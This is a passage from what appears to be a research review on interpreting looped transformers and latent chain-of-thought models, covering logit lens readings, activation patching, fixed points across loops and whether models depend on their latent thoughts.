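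Popescu and colleagues then froze both kinds of model and trained new gates on their states. The new gates worked well on the models with fixed weights but did not improve the others, so the problem was mainly with the states. For these models, an answer that appears early therefore reflects the computation rather than the readout. But the computation depends on what the training rewarded. The same kind of model needed 2.2 loops to reach 95% accuracy when all six loops had equal weight, compared with 1.4 when the early loops had more weight. The loop at which an answer becomes readable therefore does not measure how hard the task is in itself.

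On Ouro, whose training was already fixed, simple stopping rules did about as well as the gate. They were more accurate than the gate in five of 12 comparisons, by at most 0.3 percentage points, and used fewer loops in seven.

### What normalisation hides

Before applying the output matrix, most models normalise the state, which removes its length. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, multiplied Ouro-1.4B's final state by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the loss hardly changed. They call this the readout blind spot. If making the state $h_k$ after loop $k$ longer doesn't change the prediction, the loss $\mathcal{L}_k$ on that prediction has no slope in that direction:

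$$\langle \nabla_{h_k} \mathcal{L}_k,\; h_k \rangle = 0.$$

When the readout is normalised, a loss at every loop trains the predictions but does almost nothing to control the length of the state. If the model also doesn't normalise the state between loops, each loop adds to that length. Sharma and Vu trained four-loop models of this kind with 44 million and 129 million parameters. With a normalised readout and a loss at every loop, the average length after the last loop reached 39,207 in the small model and 56,051 in the large one. Without normalisation in the readout, the averages were 44 and 77.

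Sharma and Vu's result suggests another reason an answer can seem settled early, though they weren't studying sudden answers. A normalised readout depends only on the state's direction. An update of 10 at right angles to the state turns it by 27 degrees if its length is 20, but by only 0.06 degrees if its length is 10,000. In the small model with the normalised readout, perplexity was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. With the unnormalised readout, it improved from 5.14 to 4.94. A lens on the model with the normalised readout would show most tokens decided in loop 1, because the state had become too long for later loops to turn much. This can't explain the early decisions in Ouro, which normalises its state between loops.

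### When the answer appears all at once

*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) studied what some researchers call ignition, a sudden and lasting appearance of the answer. Lam-Muir trained a looped model with 30 million parameters on 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities. The questions chain up to ten facts, much like asking for the employer of the teacher of someone's friend. After every loop, Lam-Muir applied the model's own normalisation and output matrix at the answer position. The right answer was typically the top prediction after one loop for the shortest chains and after four for the longest.

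A sudden change of top token proves little by itself, because it can happen even when the right answer's lead over its best rival grows at a constant rate, for example from −3 to −1, 1 and 3. Lam-Muir therefore measured the lead. For chains of ten facts, it rose from a median of −0.8 logits to 6.4 in a single loop. In other loops, the gap between the top two tokens typically changed by only 0.07. Lam-Muir also found 71 cases in which the lead was about as close to zero as before the jump but didn't cross zero in the next loop. In 96% of the questions, the jump was larger than 90% of the changes in those cases.

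The paper's title places the event at the readout, but the same normalisation and output matrix apply after every loop, so the logits can jump only if the state changes. The state's direction turned more sharply at the loop where the logits jumped than before it, by a factor of 1.62. After normalisation the factor was 1.46, just under the threshold of 1.5 that Lam-Muir had set in advance. The evidence supports a narrower reading of the title, in which the part of the state that the output layers can read changes abruptly, but the computation leading up to that change may have been gradual and unreadable by those layers.

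Normalisation may still exaggerate the jump. Lam-Muir found that the state's norm was usually smallest in the loop where the answer appeared. Suppose the component that favours the answer stays at 2 while everything else, including support for rival answers, shrinks from 20 to 5. After normalisation, the answer's component rises from 0.10 to 0.37, although the model has added nothing to it. Measuring the answer's lead before normalisation would show how much of the jump comes from this rescaling.

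An earlier analysis by Lam-Muir suggested that the state slowed down when the answer appeared, but Lam-Muir withdrew this finding because it reflected changes in the state's length. After the jump, 96% of the state's squared movement was along its own direction, where the readout can't detect it.

### Sudden or gradual, visible or hidden

Answers seem to form gradually in Huginn and suddenly in Lam-Muir's model, but the studies averaged their results differently. Lu and colleagues averaged Huginn's results across questions at each loop, which can hide sudden jumps. If ten questions each jump at a different loop, from loop 1 to loop 10, their average rises in a straight line. Lam-Muir aligned the questions on their jumps before averaging. Aligning Huginn's curves this way might reveal jumps there too. But some of the difference is probably real. Huginn's top prediction changed about 1.5 times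 per token on average, whereas the right answer in Lam-Muir's model nearly always stayed on top once it got there.

The studies also disagree about whether intermediate results are readable. "Italy" and "eighty" were readable in Ouro, but Lu and colleagues found no clear sequence of steps in Huginn, and the intermediate entities in Lam-Muir's chains never became readable at any loop. Training is a likely reason, since Ouro was trained to make a usable prediction after every loop. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a looped model trained on written reasoning steps as well as answers. When its output layer decoded the states after the last loop, the top token matched the written reasoning 70.9% of the time. A readable chain of thought in such a model shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence of what a looped model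 does without that training.

Sometimes an intermediate result is unreadable because the model never worked it out. Wang and Reid asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the lira, and "Italy" became more prominent with each loop while "euro" faded. Huginn incorrectly answered the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared at any layer. A failure to work out the intermediate result can't explain Lu and colleagues' finding, since their 67 questions included only ones that Huginn answered correctly.

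Finding an intermediate result doesn't show that the model computed it as a step toward the answer. Merin gave Ouro-1.4B problems of the form $a + b - c$ and found a faint trace of $a + b$ after loop 4, just before the last digit of the answer. The model may have computed this sum first, but a state that contained only the answer and $c$ could give the same reading, because adding them gives $a + b$.

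## How can a circuit be found when the same layers run many times?

An attention head in a looped model might copy a name in loop 1 and do something else in loop 3, so its label needs a loop number unless someone has shown that it does the same job in every loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, describe this as a problem of addresses. Circuit discovery identifies a part of the network by its layer and head number, but in a looped model that address is the same in every loop.

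### Where to intervene

Suppose a researcher wants to know what head 5 in layer 3 does in a model that loops four times. One option is to treat each loop's copy of the head as a separate node, as in the unrolled graph, and patch only the copy in loop 2. This can show when the head matters, although its total effect isn't simply the sum of its effects in each loop.

A later loop may also repair the damage caused by a patch. Zhang and colleagues overwrote results that small looped models had already computed, then measured the damage at the same position on a scale where 1 is total damage. The damage averaged 0.95 to 0.99 in three kinds of model but only 0.02 in a fourth, which had recomputed the result. Patching a single loop of that fourth model would make the overwritten result look unimportant.

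Removing the head from all four loops at once prevents it from contributing to any repair. This shows whether the model needs the head at all, but not in which loops. The damage also accumulates, because an error in loop 1 changes the input to loops 2, 3 and 4. Editing the head's weights also affects all four loops, because they share those weights.

The researcher can also change the state that passes from one loop to the next instead of changing the heads. This tests what the model has computed by that point and whether the remaining loops use it, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible. The patch has to be partial. In Ouro, each loop depends only on the state it receives, so copying the entire state from another run continues that run and guarantees its answer. Copying the state at only one position doesn't guarantee that answer, because the rest of the state still comes from the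 original run.

### Heads in pretrained models mostly keep their roles

If attention heads kept the same role in every loop, one circuit diagram could describe all the loops. Olszowiec and colleagues tested whether heads do this in eight pretrained looped models. For each head in the last layer of the repeated block, they computed eight statistics describing where it attends. They then divided how much those statistics changed between loops by how much they typically differ between two heads. A ratio near 0 means that a head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means that it changes between loops about as much as two different heads typically differ.

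The ratio ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. About half of the movement was a drift that all the heads shared, and removing it lowered Ouro-1.4B's ratio to 0.24. The remaining movement in Ouro was nearly the same on every prompt, so it looks like a fixed adjustment for each loop rather than a response to the prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues note that looped vision transformers can behave differently, since an earlier study found heads in them that change roles.

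These statistics measure where a head attends, not what information it copies or how later layers use that information. A head that always looks up the entry for the current item would have a stable role by this measure, even if the item changed in every loop. The test also covers only one layer of each model.

### Fixed points and cycles

Heads may keep their roles partly because the state stops changing. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four pretrained models (Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted into a looped model) for 128 loops on 256 school maths problems. They measured how quickly each layer's output approached its value in the last loop. In every model except Ouro, the outputs soon settled.

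A settled model still changes its state within each loop. Take a block with two layers, $A$ followed by $B$, and suppose that the whole block returns the state $x$ unchanged, so $B(A(x)) = x$. Let $y = A(x)$ be the state between the two layers. Then

$$A(B(y)) = A(B(A(x))) = A(x) = y,$$

so $y$ also comes back unchanged after a full loop. The two states can be far apart, and the residual stream then moves from $x$ to $y$ and back to $x$ in every loop. Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in the trained models, with one fixed point per layer.

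The attention patterns also settle, because each layer computes them from the state using the same weights in every loop. Over eight loops, a layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops. This was also true of Ouro, though its state kept drifting.

*Looped Latent Attention* (2026) reports that in Huginn, with up to 32 loops, the keys and values both changed less and less from one loop to the next, but the values settled more slowly. Keys help determine where a head attends, and values hold the content it copies, so a head may attend to the right position before the content there is final. The same pattern appeared over Ouro's four loops. This doesn't contradict the drift that Blayney and colleagues found, because their run was much longer.

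Whether Ouro settles also depends on its size. Olszowiec and colleagues' criterion for settling requires a token's last changes to be less than a quarter as large as its first, which is much looser than requiring it to reach a fixed point. By this criterion, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B, but only 10% to 19% did in Ouro-1.4B, the model that Blayney and colleagues tested.

For a few tokens, the state never settles. It either orbits, oscillating over several loops, or keeps drifting slowly in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found that this happened to about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn without a system prompt, and 0.14% with a long prompt that gave the model a persona. They chose the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact rates are uncertain, but such tokens were rare at every setting they tried. For an orbiting token, even a very late loop would need its own circuit description.

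### Can one description serve every loop?

Blayney and colleagues compared the loops with ordinary models by measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention. In Ouro, this spread changed across the layers of a single loop much as it does across an entire Llama model. In the converted Llama, each loop repeated the middle of the original model's pattern, while the layers before and after the loop kept the beginning and end. Huginn's loops also repeated a pattern, but it didn't resemble that of any ordinary model that the researchers knew of.

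This makes it plausible that a circuit found in one loop also describes neighbouring loops. But two layers can spread their attention equally widely while doing different things, so similar attention profiles don't establish that their circuits match.

The description may also fail outside the range of loops used in training. Ouro's profile drifted when Blayney and colleagues ran it for many more loops than the four it was trained with. To isolate the cause, they trained small Parcae-style models with at most 16 loops. These models multiply the state carried into the next loop by a fixed number $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the profile stayed the same through 128 loops, while with $\rho = 1$ it drifted and predictions got worse. Feeding the input back in at every loop also helps a model settle. Huginn and the converted Llama feed it back in, but Ouro doesn't.

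### When loops agree because the work is finished

Comparing circuits across loops can be misleading once a model has reached a fixed point. If the model reaches its fixed point in loop 6 of 32, every later loop gets the same input and produces the same output. Patching results, feature activations and attribution graphs will then agree across loops 7 to 32, and skipping one of those loops will change nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that this agreement follows automatically and gives no information about how the model found the answer in loops 1 to 5.

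Wang and Reid found almost identical linear maps at the same place in different loops of Huginn. Some of that similarity may arise because the state has nearly stopped changing in later loops, so comparing only the earliest loops would be more informative.

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped models on two simple tasks and showed how uninformative late loops can be. All of the models solved inputs of the training length, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping a single loop never made a correct answer wrong. The similarity between neighbouring loops also didn't predict which models would do well on longer inputs.

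They therefore recorded the loop at which the answer at each position became final. One task uses sequences of rearrangements, such as swapping the first two of four objects. At every position, the model has to give the combined result of all the rearrangements so far. The models solved these sequences from left to right, at a pace that depended on the training budget. Models trained with one loop per token solved one position per loop, and those trained with one loop for every four tokens solved four.

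Patching confirmed that the edge of the solved stretch is part of the computation, not just the readout. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position in one loop, the change disrupted later positions that the model had not yet solved, but not those it had. Nearly all of this disruption spread through the attention in the block's first layer.

A loop number alone is therefore a poor label for a component in these models. In loop 5, the same attention layer may be essential at position 6 while position 2 is already finished and position 20 has no useful input. The description "carries the running result to the next unsolved position" would fit the layer in every loop, whereas a label based on loop numbers would have to change with the training budget.

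### Following arrows around a cycle

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which every intermediate result is known. The prompt lists, in random order, 16 arrows that form a single cycle through 16 numbered nodes. The model has to start at one node, follow a given number of arrows and name the node it reaches. In the paper's example, it starts at 3 and follows four arrows, through 11, 6 and 2, to 9. Training rewards only the model's written output, so the model isn't directly trained to represent 11, 6 or 2 along the way.

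The looped models were small, with 3.2 million parameters in the main version, which runs four layers eight times. Sesodia and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, to identify each node of the walk from the state just before the answer. On eight-hop questions, the nodes became readable in order:

| Layers in the block | Number of loops | Progress on an eight-hop walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three training runs, finished by loop 12 |
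| 4 | 8 | About one hop per loop, with a slow first hop and two hops in one later loop |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops per loop |

The models adapt their pace to the number of loops available, much like those of Zhang and colleagues. In the one training run that Sesodia and colleagues checked, the model didn't take the shortest route. On a twelve-hop question where four backward hops would reach the same node, it still made all twelve forward hops.

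An ordinary 32-layer model of the same total depth solved the task differently. It failed when trained at the looped models' learning rate but succeeded in four of five runs at a lower one. None of the walk was readable through most of the model's layers, and then the intermediate nodes and the answer appeared in quick succession near the end. A circuit found in an ordinary model therefore does not show how a looped model solves the same problem.

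Probes can find information that the model doesn't use, so Sesodia and colleagues also patched the state. They replaced the first prompt's state with that of a second prompt, which had the same cycle but a different starting node, at the position just before the answer and at the answer's first digit. On six-hop questions, patching after loop 2 made the model give the second prompt's answer every time in two training runs and 97% of the time in a third. In a fourth run, the patch took full effect only after loop 6. The fifth had not learned the task well, and the patch worked on only 46% to 70% of questions.

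This shows that the copied state determines which walk the model completes. But an early patch would have the same result whether the state contained the starting node, the current node or the final answer, since both prompts have the same arrows. A harder test used a second prompt with a different cycle. If the copied state contained only the current node, the remaining loops should continue the walk from that node along the first prompt's arrows. That happened in at most 19% of cases in one training run and no more often than chance, about 6%, in the other four.

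The simplest account of the algorithm, a single pointer that moves one hop per loop, is therefore not established. The state might encode a place in the list of arrows instead of a node, and that place would hold a different arrow in the other prompt. Copying a state between two prompts that list the same arrows in different orders would test this. Or other positions in the prompt might do part of the walk, and patching the answer's positions would then leave the two parts of the computation inconsistent.

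The staircase also has exceptions. One training run of the 16-loop model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, although the probes never found hops 2 to 7. Because the study traces states rather than attention heads, it identifies the steps of an algorithm but not the circuit that carries them out.

### What selects a loop's computation?

The small graph-walking models in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* don't always advance by the same number of nodes per loop. To test whether the state entering a loop makes the difference, the researchers froze a model with a two-layer block $F$ and let it run its usual six loops to answer an eight-hop question. Then they passed its state $h_6$ through a trained linear map $J$ and ran one more loop:

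$$h_7 = F(J(h_6)).$$

$J$ changes each position's vector separately, so it can't look up an arrow elsewhere in the prompt. The frozen layers have to do that. One version of $J$, trained to produce the node one hop beyond the answer, succeeded 99.6% of the time on new graphs. Another, trained to produce the node two hops beyond, succeeded 98.2% of the time. Without $J$, the extra loop advanced one hop in 48.2% of cases. The same frozen weights can therefore advance one hop or two, depending on the state they receive.

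To find out how, the researchers separated where a head attends from what it reads there. A head's output is its attention pattern $\alpha$ multiplied by the values $V$. Suppose the walk in run 1 has reached C, and run 1's graph has an arrow from C to D. In run 2, the walk is at A, and the graph has arrows from A to B and from C to E. If we copy only run 1's attention pattern into run 2, the head should attend to the entry for C but read run 2's values, so the answer should change from B to E. If we copy the head's whole output from run 1, the answer should become D.

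Both predictions held in most cases. Copying the pattern produced E 77.8% of the time, and copying the output produced D 80.9% of the time. The researchers also swapped attention patterns between one-hop and two-hop runs on the same graph. Patterns from the two-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers in the one-hop run from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse swap raised one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. In these models, then, the state determines the move largely by changing where the second layer attends.

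Because the maps are trained interventions, they show what a state can make the layers do, but not what determines their behavior in a normal run. The maps also seem to depend on moves the model has learned. In each of five matched pairs of models, one was trained only on the final answer and the other was also trained to make one hop per loop. In the models trained only on the final answer, the two-hop map worked 50.5% of the time and the one-hop map worked 66.5% of the time. In the others, the rates were 13.2% and 100%. Control also weakens when a map is applied repeatedly. When the researchers applied the one-hop map before each of three extra loops, only 56.3% of the final answers were right.

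### From small models to Ouro

The same study repeated the tests on Ouro-2.6B, after light fine-tuning on stories in which people pass a letter from one to the next. The fine-tuned model had learned to follow up to four transfers. With a trained map applied before loops 2, 3 and 4, it correctly answered 251 of 256 questions about eight transfers, up from none without the map. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads in loop 4 from the run with the map into the run without it raised the latter's score from 0 to 248. Copying patterns from the wrong loop gave a score of 0, so the loop number matters for these heads.

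But a pattern in the last loop may just point to the sentence that contains the answer. If so, the patch transfers the result of a search done in earlier loops, and the circuit that does the search remains unknown. Patching the patterns in loops 2 and 3 as well, one loop at a time, could show where the search happens.

Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to finding a loop-indexed circuit in a pretrained language model, but it needed fine-tuning, a trained map and an artificial task. The results on pretrained models without such changes show how states and attention patterns behave rather than which heads produce a particular answer. Studies of the small models give more detailed accounts, but each model was trained on one task with a definite answer at every stage. Sesodia and colleagues add that Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, and that gradients passed through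 only the last eight. Training may therefore have pushed it less than their models to assign particular hops to particular loops.

### Sparse dictionaries for a loop

Features could be better circuit nodes than whole heads, but nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder trained on a looped language model. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have applied circuit tracing with transcoders to diffusion transformers but not to looped models. *Beyond Dense States* (2026) builds a sparse transcoder into the latent reasoning process, so that each reasoning step passes through a limited set of features. This produces a new model with a more readable design, but it doesn't explain an existing looped model.

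Fixed points would complicate training an SAE. If a model runs for 32 loops and settles after five, sampling activations equally from every loop would take 27 of every 32 from a state that has almost stopped changing. The SAE could then reconstruct activations well on average but describe the first five loops badly. It would help to sample mainly from the early loops, or to encode only what changes from one loop to the next, as residualized SAEs do for image diffusion.

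Transcoders may suit looped models better than SAEs do. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer, which computes the same function in every loop, while an SAE has to fit activations that change from loop to loop. One transcoder per layer could in principle serve all the loops if its training data covered the inputs from each of them. A graph could also include direct edges between features in different loops, because the residual stream carries over from one loop to the next. The first such graph should be tested on the early loops, where a fixed point doesn't guarantee that the graph and the model agree.

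## Can the tools follow reasoning carried in latent vectors?

A latent reasoning model feeds a vector, called a latent thought, back to itself in place of a written word. This vector comes from the model's last layer, so the logit lens can decode it in the usual way. Whether the result makes sense depends on training, because neither Coconut nor CODI requires a latent thought to resemble a word.

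### Two ways to train latent thoughts

Coconut starts from a model that has learned to write out its reasoning. Training then replaces the written steps with latent thoughts in stages, beginning with the first step, and the model still has to predict the remaining text. For example, if a solution has the steps 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24, the latent thoughts that replace the first step have to carry enough information for the model to write the second. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, point out that this training encourages the latent thoughts to behave like the text they replace.

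In their own method, one model learns two tasks at once. In the teacher task, it writes its reasoning in words and then answers. In the student task, it produces six latent thoughts and then answers. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \lVert h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}} \rVert_1.$$

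The first two terms are the prediction errors on the two tasks. The third term pulls the student's activations in each of the $M$ layers towards the teacher's at one token, the colon in "The answer is:".

Training gives no latent thought a target of its own. CODI also passes each thought through a small network before feeding it back into the model, and the result may look nothing like a token's vector, even if the lens could read a number from the thought before this step. But the model also learns to write the reasoning in words using the same weights, which may keep the thoughts in a format that the output matrix can decode.

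When training CODI, Shen and colleagues leave the last reasoning step out of the teacher's text so that the model can't copy the answer from it. For a three-step problem, CODI therefore learns from only two intermediate results. With GPT-2 small, CODI solved 43.7% of school maths problems, almost as many as a model that writes out its reasoning (44.1%). Coconut solved 34.1%, and a model trained to answer directly solved 19.1%.

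### Reading an intermediate result, then replacing it

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) builds on an earlier study of a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. That study generated 1,000 word problems by filling 20 templates with small numbers. In one problem, a team of 3 members recruits 5 more, and then every member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Most of the other readings were hard to interpret, and the final answer didn't appear, as expected, since the last step was missing in training.

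The intermediate results were readable even when the model got the problem wrong, so being able to read them doesn't show that the answer depends on them. To test that, the researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average of vectors from other problems. This lowered accuracy only when those problems had a different intermediate result, and only at the third and fifth vectors. The researchers then replaced the fifth vector with one that stood for a different second result. Changing that result from 16 to 20, for example, should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the expected new answer much more often than it did with a random vector, but still not very often.

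The comparison between same and different results rules out that any foreign vector would cause the damage. It also suggests that the vector's important content is the intermediate result rather than something else about the problem. But the model doesn't rely on the vectors alone. When the researchers averaged the specific numbers out of the prompt's activations, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts.

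*Scratchpad Thinking* reports that CODI regularly alternates between storing numbers on even-numbered steps and doing arithmetic on odd-numbered steps. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the arithmetic steps.

Storage at even steps is probably consistent with the readings at the third and fifth vectors, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe number the vectors from 0, which makes the third and fifth vectors 2 and 4. They saw a similar alternation in CODI on GPT-2, but not in Coconut, and they saw no clear alternation in CODI on Llama.

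*Latent reasoning sprint 1* reports that a tuned lens trained on CODI could read the final answer at odd steps, where the plain logit lens could not. The vectors at those steps may contain the answer in a form that the output matrix can't decode, or the lens may have learned to predict it from other information in them. In the earlier study, replacing the vectors at what appear to be the same steps did no harm, so even if they contain the answer, the model doesn't seem to depend on it.

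### A task with every step known

Word problems often have several valid solutions. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* avoids this with a task in which each result depends on the one before:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the first calculation is 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, and subtracting 50 leaves 14. The second is 14 × 3 + 1 = 43, which is the answer. The researchers trained a three-layer CODI model with six latent thoughts on problems like this.

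The logit lens could decode the intermediate result, 14 in this example, at all six thoughts, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. But when the researchers corrupted the second input, patching in clean activations at the marker that opens the latent thoughts, or at the first two thoughts, recovered most of the correct answers, while patching later thoughts recovered none. When they corrupted the last input instead, patching the thoughts never helped, but patching the position just before the answer could recover every answer. The last input therefore bypasses the latent thoughts. Attention copies it directly to the answer position, where the model combines it with the stored intermediate result.

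Two further tests asked where the answer position gets that result. In the first, the researchers took two prompts with the same last input but different intermediate results, and copied the activation at one position from the second prompt into the first. In the second, they stopped the answer position from attending to the markers and thoughts, except for one:

| Position | Copying it produces the second prompt's answer | Accuracy when only this position is visible, besides the inputs |
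|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 3 | not reported | 94% |
| Thought 4 | not reported | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |

The opening marker has a large effect in the first test because its output becomes the first thought, so a change there spreads to all the others. Little information goes directly from the marker to the answer position. Changing thought 5 has almost no effect, even though it can support nearly half of the answers by itself, probably because the first four thoughts still hold the original result. Copying several late thoughts at once would test this explanation.

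These swaps are strong but incomplete evidence that the model uses the results the lens can read, and they also show that the lens can be misleading about where a result matters. An early thought might still carry the two original inputs rather than their result, and copying it would then change the answer in the same way. Swapping thoughts between inputs beginning 2, 6 and inputs beginning 3, 4 would test this. Both lead to 13, so the swap should change nothing if the thoughts carry only the result. The study of word problems included a comparison of this kind, so it is still the better evidence that the stored result itself matters.

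### Where the steps disappear

With three calculations instead of two, both intermediate results were readable in most training runs, the second near the end of the latent thoughts. With four or more, the lens and linear probes usually found only the last one or two intermediate results. This was still true with 31 calculations, and giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts didn't make more of them readable.

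Such a shortcut can work because the arithmetic discards much of the information about earlier inputs. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so 50 possible states become five. More than half of the possible inputs share a factor with 50 and therefore merge states to some degree, so the answer depends mostly on the last few inputs.

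If the modulus is a prime number, no input merges states, and the model has to track the whole history. CODI largely failed at this, getting 9% right with a modulus of 41 on sequences of up to 32 inputs, compared with 44% for 50 and 91% for 48. The last intermediate result was no longer readable either. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% with 41. CODI also scored only 17% with 46, which fits the explanation, since most of the inputs that merge states there merge them only in pairs. The same contrast appeared in a task built from arbitrary lookup tables.

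The model's poor accuracy on prime moduli suggests that it never learned to carry the full chain, so the lens and probes probably didn't just miss it.

The same study tested which part of CODI's training makes intermediate results readable. Removing the loss that aligns the student with the teacher made little difference on long problems, but also removing the teacher task made the late intermediate results unreadable. The latent thoughts therefore seem to be decodable because the model also learned to write the steps in words. A model that learned latent reasoning without written examples could be much harder to read.

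### Decoding whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions in Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B. They decoded the top ten tokens at each thought and looked for every number in a known correct solution, with each operand appearing before its result. They found the reference solution in 54% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting numbers in the question count as operands raised it to 93%.

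For the other three models, the figure was 65% to 71% with numbers from the question and only 8% to 17% without them, because their thoughts mostly hold results rather than operands. Chance matches are too rare to explain this, since a search for five solutions to unrelated problems found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. The search worked much less well on longer problems. For CODI on GPT-2, its success rate fell from 85% for two-step solutions to 20% for five-step ones.

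They also developed a method that doesn't need a known solution. For example, a problem says that Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and a thought decodes to 17. That number could come from 22 − 5, or from 5 + 22 − 10 if the problem also contains a 10. When they changed the 5 to a 6, the thought changed to 16, which matches the first calculation. The second would have given 18.

The researchers tried three such changes to the prompt for each step. In Coconut on GPT-2, they could verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers if only one of the three changes had to work, and for 67% if all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a monitor could perhaps treat the lack of a verified solution as a warning sign. Because these tests edit the prompt rather than the thought, they establish how the thought gets its value but not whether the answer depends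 on it.

### Can the models do without their thoughts?

The simplest way to test whether a model needs its latent thoughts is to remove them. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, using school maths problems and logic puzzles. The puzzles ask which category something belongs to, given interlinked statements such as "every bompus is a wumpus".

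| Model | Logic, with thoughts | Logic, without | Maths, with thoughts | Maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

On the logic puzzles, Coconut's latent thoughts make no difference. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got the same result by ending the latent reasoning early. But Coconut's developers had decoded the thoughts on these puzzles and concluded that the model searches several paths at once. If it does search this way, it doesn't need the latent thoughts to do so.

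Removing the latent thoughts lowers accuracy on maths, but this doesn't show that the thoughts improve the model's answers. Removal puts the model in a condition that was absent at the end of its training, which could lower accuracy by itself. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent thoughts. Coconut on GPT-2 was 22.4% accurate when answering directly and 22.1% accurate after latent thoughts. Latent thoughts raised accuracy by about six points for CODI on GPT-2 and lowered it by about two for CODI on Llama. The earlier study of CODI on Llama had found a gain of about five points using the same kind of comparison, so the benefit varies from one training run to another.

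### The same readings without any feedback

Aswal and colleagues also tested whether readable intermediate results are specific to latent reasoning. Their main control was a model that went through Coconut's staged training but had fixed learned vectors at its thought positions instead of its own fed-back output. The logit lens decoded correct intermediate results from this control more often than from CODI. When the researchers inserted thought positions into the input of a GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning, even that model showed some of the alternation that *Scratchpad Thinking* describes. On the logic puzzles, the main control also reproduced Coconut's apparent search.

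So neither pattern is evidence that feeding vectors back produces the reasoning. But the control doesn't show that the readable results go unused. A transformer can compute at a position whose input is fixed, because attention brings in information from the prompt. Removing those positions lowered the control's maths accuracy from 26.4% to 21.4% on GPT-2, and from 26.8% to 3.9% on Llama.

Aswal and colleagues measured the thoughts' influence directly by running the model on one problem while patching in all the thoughts from another. On maths with GPT-2, this largely restored the other problem's output in both Coconut and CODI, even though the prompt still described the first problem. On the logic puzzles, it had no effect. On maths with Llama, it worked for CODI but hardly at all for Coconut. Coconut's accuracy had nevertheless fallen by almost two thirds without its thoughts, so some of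 that fall may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

According to Aswal and colleagues, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that latent thoughts have uneven effects, which don't simply pass from each thought to the next, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that the early thoughts matter most and are easiest to steer.

### Larger models and harder tasks

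The largest model in the experiments that report model sizes has about a billion parameters, and most of the problems need only a few steps of simple arithmetic. No comparable experiment on a much larger latent reasoning model appears to have been published.

The evidence about scale is mixed. When the base model changed from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama-3.2-1B, the share of solutions that Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify changed by at most eight percentage points for CODI but fell by up to 49 for Coconut. Size may not be the cause, because the two base models also differ in their original training and the researchers trained Coconut on them with different schedules.

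*The Weight of Silence* (2026) studies chess rather than maths or logic. It trains a model to reason in latent vectors and then applies reinforcement learning, after which 61% of the model's moves are legal. The paper argues that the model's weights matter more than its latent vectors. If so, a lens on those vectors would miss most of the computation behind a move, however well it decoded them.
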